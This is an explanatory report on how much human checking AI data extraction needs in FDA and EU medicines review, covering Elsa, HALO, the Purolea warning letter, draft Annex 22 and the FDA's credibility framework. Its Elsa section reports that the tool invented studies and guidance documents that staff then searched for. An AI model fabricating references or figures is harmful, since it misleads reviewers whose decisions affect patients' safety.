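# Human checking in AI-assisted regulatory review: when extractions can go unchecked and which judgements stay with experts

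## What regulatory reviewers check and what AI tools now do for them

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a public regulator reviews the evidence that the medicine works and is safe enough for its purpose. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this in the United States, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) shares the work with national agencies in the European Union. The company submits a dossier of trial reports, laboratory results and manufacturing data, which can run to millions of pages, according to The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* (2026). US and EU regulators now give their staff generative AI tools to search these documents, copy facts out of them and draft summaries. Researchers who write systematic reviews, which gather all the studies on a medical question, have begun to use similar tools for similar work. In both settings, someone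 has to decide how much of the output a person must still check.

### From document to decision

A reviewer's work is a series of tasks. Suppose a company applies to sell a new blood-pressure drug, and a reviewer wants to know whether it harms the liver. She first finds the relevant documents: the main trial report, the appendices with individual patient histories, earlier correspondence with the company, and the agency's own guidance on liver injury. She then extracts the facts from the trial report. Liver enzymes were above a set limit in 12 of 400 patients on the drug and 4 of 400 on placebo. Next she recalculates the rates, which are 3 per cent and 1 per cent, a difference of two percentage points, or one extra case for every 50 patients treated.

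The documents don't contain the answers to the reviewer's remaining questions. She appraises the quality of the study, checking, for instance, whether the investigators tested everyone's blood on the same schedule and whether more patients dropped out of one group than the other. She also judges whether the drug was the cause, since some of the 12 may have had hepatitis or taken another medicine that damages the liver. Finally, she and her colleagues weigh benefit against risk, deciding whether the strokes the drug prevents justify one extra case in 50, and for which patients.

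*Extraction* here means copying a stated fact, such as a dose, a count or a date, from a source document into a structured record. A *scientific judgement* is a conclusion the documents do not state, such as whether a drug caused an injury or whether its benefits outweigh its risks. Recording an event as "serious" is extraction if the trial report classes it that way, but a judgement if the reviewer has to decide from the patient's history.

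At the Food and Drug Law Institute conference in May 2026, FDA officials estimated that staff used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, regulatory history and submissions, according to the law firm Skadden. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) gives the example of a new surgical implant, for which a reviewer may need earlier internal submissions, the clearances of related devices, the main clinical study and a separate database of reported device faults.

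### Three ways an extraction can fail

An extraction can be omitted, wrong or invented. With the blood-pressure drug, the errors might look like this:

- Omitted: the record lists 12 patients and leaves out a thirteenth, whose liver failure appears only in an appendix.
- Wrong: the record gives 21 patients where the report gives 12.
- Invented: the record cites a second liver study that no one ever carried out.

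A hallucination is material that a language model has invented. A reviewer who follows a citation back to its page can discover that a number is wrong or that the cited study isn't there. An omission leaves no citation to follow, so she can find it only by searching the source herself.

An extraction error also affects every later judgement based on it, even those made by experts. If the extraction gives 21 cases instead of 12, the drug's rate becomes 5.25 per cent, and the reviewer sees one extra case for about every 24 patients rather than every 50.

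### The vocabulary of checking

*Verification* means a person compares a tool's output with the source document and corrects it. In *independent double extraction*, two extractors work without seeing each other's answers, and someone then resolves their differences. In a *human-in-the-loop* arrangement, a person reviews a tool's output before anyone acts on it, but the term does not specify how closely. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and miss its errors.

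How much checking a tool needs depends on its *context of use*, which is the question it helps to answer and the part its output plays in the decision. A count that a statistician will recompute from patient data has a different context of use from one that goes straight into the prescribing information. An *acceptance criterion* is the level of performance, set before testing, that a tool must reach on a stated task, such as no more than one wrong dose in 200. *Robustness evidence* is evidence that the tested performance holds for other documents, subgroups and software versions, and across repeated runs.

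Some tools give each output a *confidence score*, a number or grade for how likely it is to be right, and an agency could use these scores to decide what a person needs to check. Suppose a tool extracts 1,000 facts and the agency accepts 700 of them without a human check. *Coverage*, the share accepted this way, is 70 per cent, and the *review burden*, the share a person must check, is 30 per cent. If 14 of the 700 are wrong and the checkers miss 3 errors among the other 300, the *residual error*, the share of all 1,000 facts still wrong after checking, is 17 in 1,000, or 1.7 per cent.

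### Elsa and HALO at the FDA

The FDA gave all its staff access to Elsa, an internal AI assistant, in June 2025. According to Athni, the agency intended it for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects, comparing drug labels, reviewing trial protocols and selecting sites for inspection. Elsa first ran on Anthropic's language model, Claude, and the FDA later switched it to Google's Gemini.

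Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, told a conference that month that Elsa "can't hallucinate" when staff work on documents, because the system forces it to give citations. He later told the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS) that this held only when staff ran Elsa against a document library, and that without one it could hallucinate like any other large language model. Even the qualified claim is too strong if applied to extraction errors in general. A forced citation helps expose an invented source, but a program can cite a real page and still copy the wrong figure from it, or miss the figure on the next page.

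In July 2025 CNN spoke to six current and former FDA employees, according to Gizmodo's *FDA's New Drug Approval AI Is Generating Fake Studies*. Three said Elsa was helpful for work like meeting notes and summaries, and three said it made up studies or misrepresented real ones. NOTUS's *‘They Have To Figure Out If They Can Trust The Software’* reports that one FDA reviewer gave up on using Elsa for letters that cite FDA guidance to drug companies, because it produced guidance documents that did not exist. One of these documents was so plausible that colleagues searched for it on the agency's network.

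The official replies were not fully consistent. Marty Makary, the commissioner at the time, told CNN that he had not heard those specific concerns and that use of Elsa was voluntary, according to Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies*. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, called CNN's account a mischaracterisation and dismissed its sources as disgruntled former employees and people who had never used the current version. But a department spokesperson wrote to NOTUS that language models "inherently hallucinate" and that the FDA had therefore put in guardrails, disclaimers and training.

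These accounts are good evidence that Elsa invented references in ordinary use, but not of how often, because nobody counted the correct answers. At the time, Elsa had no access to the agency's files, according to the reviewer who spoke to NOTUS, and the FDA has since replaced the model it ran on.

BioSpace's *Mikhail, Davis embody the FDA’s stabilization, Seehafer signals AI revolution is coming* notes that in December 2025 the FDA announced agentic AI, programs that carry out several steps of a task in sequence, for jobs that include pre-market review and validating reports. On 6 May 2026 the FDA launched Elsa 4.0 and HALO (Harmonized AI & Lifecycle Operations for Data), a platform that combines more than 40 separate sources of application and submission data. Staff previously had to upload documents for each chat, but the agency has begun connecting the two systems so that staff can query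 the data directly. Elsa 4.0 also turns scanned pages into searchable text, analyses numerical data, draws charts and generates documents.

Elsa can therefore find documents as well as summarise them. This probably makes omissions harder to notice, because a reviewer who queries a platform sees only what the search returned, whereas one who chose and uploaded ten documents knew what the answer should cover. Sridhar Mantha, then the FDA's acting chief information officer, described retrieval-augmented generation, in which the program looks up relevant passages and the model composes its answer from them. According to Skadden, he said that this, combined with a standard way of connecting models to databases, lets staff trace an answer back to its source. This is only a partial safeguard, because tracing an answer does not reveal what the search missed.

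Steven Musser, an associate commissioner for food research, said at the same conference that current tools do not interpret the quality of evidence. A tool may report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without assessing which studies were any good. He also said that answers can vary from one query to the next. Officials there said that AI makes no regulatory decisions today, but they would not rule out its doing so in the future, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*.

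Several of the people who made these statements have since left. Makary resigned in May 2026, and Walsh and Mantha had also left by July. That month, a former FDA official told Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, that it was unclear who now governed the agency's AI work. In September the administration created the post of deputy commissioner for technology and AI and appointed Jared Seehafer. The agency still has no permanent head, and Sara Brenner became acting commissioner on 30 November, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. Since 16 November, under an executive order of 29 September 2026, the FDA (2026) has used "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in new public documents. The order uses the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name implies no new capability.

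### The European network

European regulators use tools from several agencies rather than one assistant for everybody. EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) describes the main uses as searching for knowledge, supporting personal productivity and automating processes. Scientific Explorer, open to EU regulators since March 2024, began as a tool for searching EMA's advice to drug developers, and in 2025 it expanded to include initial marketing applications for human medicines. The Swedish Medical Products Agency offers its European colleagues a toolbox that helps assessors navigate product information and identify relevant guidelines. The toolbox includes REGULUS, a generative tool that processes documents and answers regulatory questions.

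The network's catalogue also includes tools that extract information, notably from summaries of product characteristics, the official European documents that tell doctors how to use a medicine. Others triage safety reports or screen the scientific literature for side effects. In workshops with national agencies, the network collected 61 further possible uses. It plans a shared collection of tested prompts, the written instructions that staff give to a model, to support the uses that involve drafting, summarising, validation and quality assurance.

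Most, but not all, of this belongs to the early links of the chain. One Swedish tool, SCHEMA, supports "read-across", which means using safety data on known molecules to infer the likely hazards of a new one. The FDA uses AI to help assess from published literature whether substances are more or less toxic. Neither use is extraction in the sense defined above, because the conclusion is not in the documents. Triage is a less obvious case, since the order in which people read safety reports can affect how soon they notice a danger.

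### Agency claims and independent measurements

Agencies and their political heads have mostly given figures on uptake and speed. The Decoder reported that Walsh put the share of FDA staff who regularly use generative AI at about 1 per cent in early 2025 and above 80 per cent by April 2026. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told a congressional committee that more than 90 per cent of FDA reviewers use AI tools. As reported, neither figure distinguishes staff who use AI to dictate meeting notes from those who use it to extract data on deaths from a trial report.

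The FDA has claimed that early pilots cut some administrative tasks from ten days to 20 minutes. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* that the agency also claims to handle freedom-of-information requests, of which it receives 12,000 a year, 85 per cent more efficiently than by hand. It is unclear whether these figures include the time people spend on verification. This matters because, as Athni warns, correcting errors could make reviews longer.

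The only accuracy figure is for AI-assisted redaction, the blacking-out of confidential passages before release, which officials said is 98 per cent accurate. The figure is almost impossible to interpret without knowing how it was measured. If one passage in 50 is confidential, a program that redacted nothing would also be right about 98 per cent of passages. Redaction is also a different task from extraction, so even if the figure were well founded, a drug reviewer could infer little from it about how accurately AI extracts doses or deaths.

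The FDA states that human experts "verify all inputs, analytic processes, and output implementation". This broad wording does not commit anyone to comparing each extracted fact with its source, and the agency's announcement does not describe how staff carry out or record the verification. The agency has an internal framework, REN Bench, that tests model outputs against its own datasets, but Skadden's account of it includes no results. EMA acknowledges that gaps remain in research on AI tools for regulatory assessment, including model validation and audit.

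None of the announcements, legal briefings and press reports cited here gives the method, sample and error rate of an evaluation of Elsa or a European tool, though an agency may have published such an evaluation elsewhere. Outside researchers have measured how often people and other AI tools make extraction errors, but their results cannot be assumed to apply to the tools that regulators use.

### Two questions and three positions

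Some people think a person should check every output of an AI tool before anyone relies on it, whatever the tool's record. Others think agencies should check less as tests show a tool to be reliable for a particular task, and should spend the time saved where errors are more likely or more harmful. A third view is that scientific judgements, such as those about cause or about benefit and risk, should stay with experts who are accountable for them, however accurately the tools extract information.

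## The case for checking every output

The case for checking every AI output rests on four claims: one wrong value can change a decision, a fluent error looks just like a correct answer, whoever signs a document is responsible for all of it, and no agency has published error rates that would justify checking less. The FDA has taken a similar position with drug manufacturers, most fully in an April 2026 warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a Michigan company.

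### The argument for full checking

A drug's specification sets the limits that each batch must meet. Suppose a specification allows at most 0.1 per cent of a toxic impurity, but an AI tool copies the limit as 1.0 per cent. Batches with 0.5 per cent will then pass until someone notices the error. A tool with high average accuracy can still make errors in a record that holds many values. If it copies each value correctly 99.5 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that a record of 500 values contains no error is about 8 per cent.

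Most extraction errors would do no harm. A wrong postcode for a trial site wouldn't change anyone's view of the drug, so a critic could propose checking only the values that matter. Advocates of full checking can answer that reviewers often learn which values matter only later. The date of a blood test seems routine until someone asks whether a patient's liver was failing before the first dose. This answer is weaker where reviewers can list the critical values in advance, as they usually can with doses, deaths and specification limits.

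Reviewers also can't safely check only what looks wrong. A person who can't read a figure may leave a gap or a question mark, whereas a language model may write a wrong figure in the same format and tone as a right one. Elsa's invented guidance was plausible enough that FDA staff searched for it. A confidence score could warn reviewers of errors, but only if tests show that low scores identify them.

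The law is fairly clear about who is responsible. *FDA's warning letter suggests growing scrutiny of AI overreliance* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, tells life-science companies that they remain fully responsible for AI outputs, including errors and omissions. But people can be responsible for work without repeating it. A manufacturer that hires a testing laboratory is responsible for the quality of its drugs. It doesn't rerun every test, but it does need good reason to trust the laboratory. Likewise, the person who signs needs good reason to trust the AI's outputs, which could come from checking each one or from good evidence of a low error rate.

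The case for checking every output therefore depends most on the claim that no error rates have been published, and that claim needs a small qualification. IntuitionLabs' *EMA AI Observatory 2025*, a vendor's summary of the European agency's annual report, gives F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.94 for Scientific Explorer, the EU regulators' search tool. An F1 score combines precision, the share of returned items that are correct, with recall, the share of correct items that the tool finds. If both are 0.94, a tool that should find 1,000 items misses 60 and returns 60 wrong ones. Errors on that scale would be a reason to keep checking. The scores may also be a poor measure of how accurately any tool copies doses or death counts, since searching and extracting are different tasks.

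### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA inspected Purolea's plant in Livonia, Michigan, in October 2025 and sent the letter on 2 April 2026. The company made homeopathic drugs, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. According to the FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), an investigator found insects, filth and leaves in the building. Purolea had also released drugs without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit, the group with authority to approve or reject drugs and procedures, failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release.

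Purolea told the investigators that it used AI agents to help it comply with FDA rules. It had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records, which set out how to make and test a product. The FDA responded that a company using AI to help create documents must review them to ensure that they are accurate and comply with good manufacturing practice. It cited Purolea's failure to do so as a violation of federal drug regulations (21 CFR 211.22(c)).

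The agency also accused Purolea of overreliance on AI. The company had distributed drugs without process validation, which is evidence that a manufacturing process consistently makes a product that meets its specification. When the investigators pointed this out, the company said it hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent "never told" it.

Purolea had stopped making drugs by the time the FDA sent the warning letter. The FDA wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI for this kind of work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". The agency can follow a warning letter with legal action, including seizure of products or an injunction.

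Adrien counts this as the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI (*FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI*, 2026). BioSpace reports that it appears to be the first to deal explicitly with AI in drug manufacturing (*FDA’s first AI-focused cGMP warning letter signals new scrutiny for manufacturers*). James Boiani, a lawyer at Epstein Becker Green, told BioSpace that he considered it a traditional enforcement action, since the FDA had often cited companies for poor oversight by a quality unit.

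The regulations support him. Under the eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*, the quality unit must approve or reject all procedures and specifications that affect a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. The rule doesn't mention AI, and it applies regardless of who or what drafted the document. Under *§ 211.192 Production record review*, also in the eCFR, the quality unit must review and approve all production and control records before a batch leaves the plant. Drug manufacturers had to review all these documents long before AI could draft them.

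The letter is good evidence of the FDA's position, but not of how accurate AI is. In the redacted version that was published, the FDA did not identify a wrong value in any of the AI-written documents. It objected that the company had not reviewed them, so the violation would have stood even if every page had been correct.

### What counts as a review

Michael Davis, then acting director of the FDA's drug centre, later put the demand in more general terms. He accepted that AI can be a legitimate aid, but said that "an expert human representative" of the quality unit must review, clear and authorise any output "before it can be acted upon". He also said the FDA would treat overreliance as a violation. Inside Health Policy reported his statement, and the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes it. The FDA made Davis's appointment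 permanent on 8 September, according to *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

The letter required an "authorized" person, and Davis's addition of the word "expert" is important. Proofreading alone would not have revealed that Purolea's documents left out process validation, because the reviewer had to know that the law required it.

Neither Davis nor the letter defines a review. A review could be a signature, a quick read or a line-by-line comparison with a source. If a tool has copied an impurity limit of 0.1 per cent as 1.0 per cent, a signature won't catch the error, and a quick read probably won't either, because 1.0 per cent is a plausible limit. A line-by-line comparison should catch it, but is possible only where there is a source. Purolea's AI agents wrote new procedures, so a reviewer would have had to judge them against the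 regulations and the science of the product. Checking an extracted dose is easier because the regulator can find the right answer in the dossier.

DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) advises companies to tell staff clearly how, when and where to document that qualified people have reviewed and approved AI outputs. A company could follow this advice and still have only signatures, which don't show whether reviewers looked for errors. Mondaq (2026) carries stricter advice to keep audit trails showing that reviewers actively find and fix gaps in what the AI produced. Both recommendations come from law firms, and the FDA might accept less or ask for more.

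### The FDA's own reviewers

The FDA addressed its letter to one manufacturer, and the regulation it cited governs manufacturers' quality units. Neither the letter nor the regulation binds the agency's own staff when they use Elsa to review an application. In *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*, Turow (2026) warned companies that the FDA's growing use of AI on their submissions raises questions about accuracy.

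The letter's reasoning seems to apply to the agency as well. A reviewer who relies on an extraction is answerable for the assessment, and she is no better than a manufacturer at spotting an error in fluent text. The contexts of use arguably differ, because a wrong limit in a specification affects every batch made under it, while an extracted figure may be only one of several inputs to a review. This difference would justify lighter checks on some of the agency's extractions, but not on a figure that could decide the outcome by itself. The FDA has said that its experts verify AI outputs but has not explained how. An inspector would presumably require a manufacturer that said the same to produce records of its checks.

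### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, takes a different approach to human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the current text, which covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context of use. They must enable the people overseeing a system to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. An organisation could plausibly meet these requirements by monitoring a system and checking samples of its output.

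Article 14(5) is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a street camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. EU lawmakers could evidently have required a check of every output for other uses too, but Article 14 requires it only for this one.

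None of this is in force yet. An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

A medicines agency's review tools probably fall outside Article 14. The Act applies to EU agencies such as EMA, and the European Data Protection Supervisor will supervise the AI systems they use, according to the EDPS's *Towards trustworthy AI in the EU public administration* (2026). But the list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* does not include assessing a company's application to sell a medicine. The closest entry covers AI that public authorities use to decide whether a person is eligible for benefits or services, including healthcare.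 The European Commission's draft examples exclude a tool that assesses companies' claims for costs from that entry, because the claims do not come from individuals. By the same reasoning, the entry would not cover a tool that extracts data from a company's dossier. This is an inference, and neither EMA nor the Commission appears to have ruled on the point.

The same examples, from the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), offer some support for full checking. The Commission would exempt a tool that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on a person's healthcare benefits from the high-risk rules, partly because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. In the other example, a chatbot answers factual questions, such as the applicant's age, and the official must review the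 information it supplies. This is a weaker safeguard, since she could read a wrong age and have no reason to doubt it. Both exemptions depend on a human check, and an authority that dropped it would lose part of its claim to the exemption. However, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Time saved and tested reliability

Full checking may use up the time that AI saves. Suppose a reviewer needs four minutes to extract a fact by hand, so that 1,000 facts take her about 67 hours. With a tool, she needs three minutes to find each source passage and compare it, or 50 hours. This saves 17 hours, but she has checked only the facts the tool extracted. To find any it missed, she must also search the documents herself, and if that takes another 20 hours, she would have finished sooner without the tool. An advocate of full checking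 could accept the extra time for a drug specification, where an error might affect thousands of patients, but it is harder to justify for the postcodes of trial sites.

In the National Law Review article, lawyers from Boiani's firm raise the possibility of a more flexible standard, under which the FDA would ask only for a reasonable basis for relying on a tool, and the amount of review would fall as the tool's validated reliability rose. They do not claim that this is the FDA's current position. They warn that until the agency clarifies its position and explains what validation it would accept, quality-unit staff have little incentive to review less, because the FDA could hold them responsible for violations.

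In the Purolea letter, the FDA criticised the company for relying on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report a supplier's own tests of an ingredient, without establishing at appropriate intervals that those tests were reliable. This implies that a manufacturer may give some weight to a certificate once it has tested the supplier's reliability and continues to do so. The FDA could treat an AI tool in much the same way.

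Advocates of full checking can reply that this validation is missing. A manufacturer can send an ingredient to a second laboratory and compare the results, but the FDA has not established an equivalent test for AI tools or a passing score. The National Law Review article suggests that some of the draft guidance the drug centre planned for 2026 might help, or that the FDA could create a voluntary programme to assess tools, as it already does for some methods used in drug development. The EU's draft Annex 22, on AI in medicine manufacturing, would have companies set acceptance criteria before they test a model.

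Full checking could also produce some of the missing evidence. If an agency compared 5,000 extractions with their sources and logged every correction, it could estimate the tool's error rate on its own documents, although the estimate would be too low if the checkers missed errors. The agency would learn nothing about the tool's accuracy if staff signed off the extractions without comparing them with the sources.

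## The case for checking less as tested reliability rises

The case for checking less starts from the idea that human checking and prior testing both control the risk that someone acts on a wrong value. If tests show that a tool seldom makes errors on a given task, its users can check less of its output. How much less depends on how serious the consequences of an error would be.

Suppose a tool gets 20 of every 1,000 values wrong, and people who check all 1,000 catch 16 of those errors, leaving four. A better tool that gets only four of every 1,000 wrong would leave the same number with no checking. An agency could reasonably stop checking the postcodes of trial sites, since four wrong ones would hardly matter. It could still decide to check doses with either tool, because four wrong doses might injure patients.

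Testing is an imperfect substitute for checking because it only estimates how many errors there are, while a check can remove them. The estimate holds only for documents similar to those tested. An agency that reduces its checks before it has the test results is accepting more risk.

### Draft Annex 22

In July 2025 the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates from the EU and elsewhere, published a draft text on AI for the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines. The draft would apply to drug manufacturers, not to the agencies that review their applications, but it links testing to checking more explicitly than any other drug regulator's text discussed below.

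PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The company first describes the model's intended use and the data it will receive. An expert in the manufacturing process then sets acceptance criteria before the company tests the model on data that its developers have not used. The company should match its effort to the risk.

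Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 cover models whose output informs a person's decision. If the company has tested such a model less, clause 3.3 requires the description of intended use to include the operator's responsibility. The company should also monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, it should keep records of the human review and may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how far it has tested the model.

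In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari reads these clauses as letting a company test the model less if it documents and monitors the person as part of the process. He thinks the second part is harder, because most teams have far more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) similarly finds an "inverse relationship" between assurance about the model and assurance about the people who control it.

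Under both clauses, less testing leads to more checking. No clause states that a company which tests more may check less, but this is a fair inference, because the possible duty to review every output applies only where the company has reduced its testing, and the draft also covers models that fully automate a task.

Monitoring an operator's performance would require testing as well as counting signatures. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can spot particular faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. A company could plant 50 wrong values among 1,000 correct ones and count how many a reviewer finds. If she finds 30, her review offers much less protection than a reader would assume from a log of 1,050 approvals.

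Bhandari describes a case in which full review failed. A European client had built an AI tool to classify deviations (departures from approved manufacturing procedures) by risk. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable by itself. When Bhandari and the client compared several months of results by site, they found that the tool had rated every deviation from one site as medium or low risk, though some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products. This site did packaging, and the tool scored its deviations low because their descriptions lacked words such as "sterile".

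This account shows that a person can check every output and still miss a pattern that is visible only across many of them. It comes from one consultant describing an unnamed client, so it can't establish how often reviewers miss such errors. A test on deviations from the packaging site would probably have exposed the fault before anyone relied on the tool, so the account doesn't support light testing either.

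### Clause 4.3 and the human baseline

Clause 4.3 requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company has to know how well that process performs. Suppose clerks copy impurity limits from scanned laboratory reports into batch records, and the company wants a text-recognition model to do it instead. If the clerks get 6 in 1,000 wrong, the model must get no more than 6 in 1,000 wrong. The company can learn the clerks' error rate only by comparing a sample of their work with the original reports.

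Drapeau believes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating. He offers no survey to support this, but if he is right, many companies would have to measure their own staff's error rate before they could test a model properly. Without that error rate, a company also can't know how much protection full checking provides.

Matching the human error rate may also be too low a standard. If the clerks made many errors, the model could make almost as many and still pass. Its five errors might also do more harm than the clerks' six if all five were misplaced decimal points. Clause 4.2 partly addresses these problems by allowing different acceptance criteria for different subgroups, so the company could demand near-perfect results for toxic impurities and accept more errors elsewhere.

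### Undecided results

Under clause 9.2, the company should consider having a model mark a result "undecided" when its confidence score is very low, instead of giving an unreliable answer. For example, if a text-recognition model could not determine whether a smudged limit was 0.1 or 1.0 per cent, it would leave the field open and a person would read the page. This would let the company direct its checkers to the results most likely to be wrong. Under the draft, the company chooses the threshold.

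Drapeau doubts that low scores would reliably identify generative models' errors. Such a model assigns probabilities to the next piece of text, and a high probability means that the wording is likely, not that the statement is true. A language model might therefore copy a limit wrongly and still assign the error a high probability. The draft would avoid this problem in critical work by barring manufacturers from using language models there.

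### The exclusion of large language models

The draft accepts only models that are static (they do not keep learning during use) and deterministic (identical inputs always produce identical outputs). It therefore excludes generative AI and large language models, which "should not be used in critical GMP applications". Manufacturers may use them for non-critical work, but qualified staff must always be responsible for ensuring that the outputs suit their purpose.

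Determinism makes it easier to rely on a test result later, because the model will process the same document the same way each time. It doesn't make the model accurate, since a deterministic model could still misread every 0.1 as 1.0.

The exclusion sharply limits how far the draft supports checking less, because a company could not use a language model in a critical application, however well it performed in testing. Elsa runs on a language model, as do many other tools that extract text. The draft doesn't apply to regulators, but an extracted death count that could decide an approval seems at least as critical as many factory records.

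Drapeau gives two reasons why a manufacturer would struggle to apply the draft's controls to a language model bought from a supplier. The manufacturer can't inspect the training data, so it can't prove that the model has never seen the test documents. The supplier may also change the model without the manufacturer's knowledge, so the old test results may no longer apply.

He argues that drug manufacturers already deal with variability, because people vary too. They control it by training staff, qualifying them for particular tasks and reassessing them. He would have companies do the same for a particular person using a particular version of a system on a particular task. His model is a simulation that makers of sterile drugs run, in which operators carry out the whole filling process with a test medium in place of the drug. The people, room and equipment pass or fail together. This would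 give better evidence than testing the software alone, but it would not by itself reduce checking, since the person remains part of what the company is testing.

### The consultation and the June 2026 workshop

The public consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025. EMA said in February 2026 that the consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, according to Pharmaceutical Online. The responses suggested support for allowing generative AI in medicines manufacturing, and EMA has since reconsidered the exclusion. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* (2026) describes a workshop where experts presented evidence in an open session on 30 June and the drafting group reviewed it in private on 1 July.

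EMA asked the experts how reliably guardrails, which are technical controls on a model's behaviour, can prevent or detect invented data. It also asked how much human oversight a company with guardrails would still need, what evidence would justify relying on the guardrails, and whether no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough for some critical decisions. These questions show that EMA was willing to consider an alternative to the ban, but not that it had decided to adopt one.

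The annex was still a draft on 4 November, when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's article, so the exclusion and the clauses on human review could change. EMA's inspectors planned to give the Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026, according to Drapeau.

### The FDA's draft credibility framework

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025) is for companies and others that use AI to produce information supporting regulatory decisions about drugs. It sets out seven steps for establishing a model's credibility, which it defines as trust in the model's performance for a particular context of use. A company defines the question it wants to answer and the model's context of use, then assesses the risk. It then plans how to establish credibility, carries out the plan, documents the results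 and decides whether the model is adequate.

Model risk has two components. *Model influence* is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. The FDA rates each separately and combines them, so risk rises as either increases.

The guidance illustrates this with two invented drugs. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, and in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now proposes using an AI model to predict who is at low risk and can go home. Model influence is high because nothing else determines where a participant is monitored, and the consequence is high because someone could have the reaction far from treatment. The model risk is therefore high.

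Drug B is an injection that comes in vials, and an AI system checks the volume in every vial from images. An incorrect volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch before release, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium.

In the second example, the manufacturer reduces the risk without measuring every vial again, because the sample provides evidence that does not come from the AI system. A reviewer adds the same kind of evidence when she counts the patients in the trial report herself, but not when she merely finds the tool's count plausible.

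The amount of testing should match the risk. For a high-risk model, the FDA would expect stricter acceptance criteria and more detail about them. Companies should test a model on data independent of those used to develop it and report every performance estimate with a confidence interval, a range that expresses statistical uncertainty. If a person works with the model, companies should evaluate the two together. For example, if a tool gets 20 of 1,000 values wrong, and a reviewer corrects 15 of them but wrongly changes 5 correct values, 10 errors remain. Testing the tool alone would not reveal that number.

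If the evidence falls short, the final step gives the company several options. It can add other evidence so that the decision depends less on the model, or it can test more rigorously or develop the model with more data. It can also add controls to reduce the risk, change its modelling approach, or revise or abandon the proposed use. The first two options let a company trade checking against testing, and it may choose whichever is cheaper or more practical.

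The guidance excludes AI used in drug discovery. It also excludes AI that companies use for operational efficiency, such as drafting a submission, if this does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. A tool that copies trial results into a submission may or may not be covered, and the FDA encourages companies to ask if they are unsure. The guidance does not set rules for FDA reviewers who use Elsa.

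The guidance contains no numerical threshold either. Its two examples stop at the risk assessment, so a company can learn that Drug B's model is medium-risk but not how many test images it needs or how many misread vials are too many. The FDA explains that the right activities depend on details of each development programme that invented examples can't capture. The guidance isn't binding, and Drapeau still described it as a draft in August 2026.

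### The joint principles of January 2026

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and EMA agreed on ten principles for good practice in using AI to develop medicines. They include a risk-based approach, a clear context of use and management of a system over its whole life. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that they also call for risk-based assessments of how complete systems perform. A complete system plausibly includes the people who use the software, although the phrase is ambiguous.

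Pharmapractice's *Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств*, a Russian trade report, calls the risk-based principle the key element of the rules US and EU regulators have agreed for AI in drug development. Under this principle, the amount of validation and the depth of oversight depend on the context of use and how far a system could influence clinical or regulatory decisions. Tools that support analysis need only basic controls, while those that analyse trial results or help form regulatory conclusions need much stricter ones.

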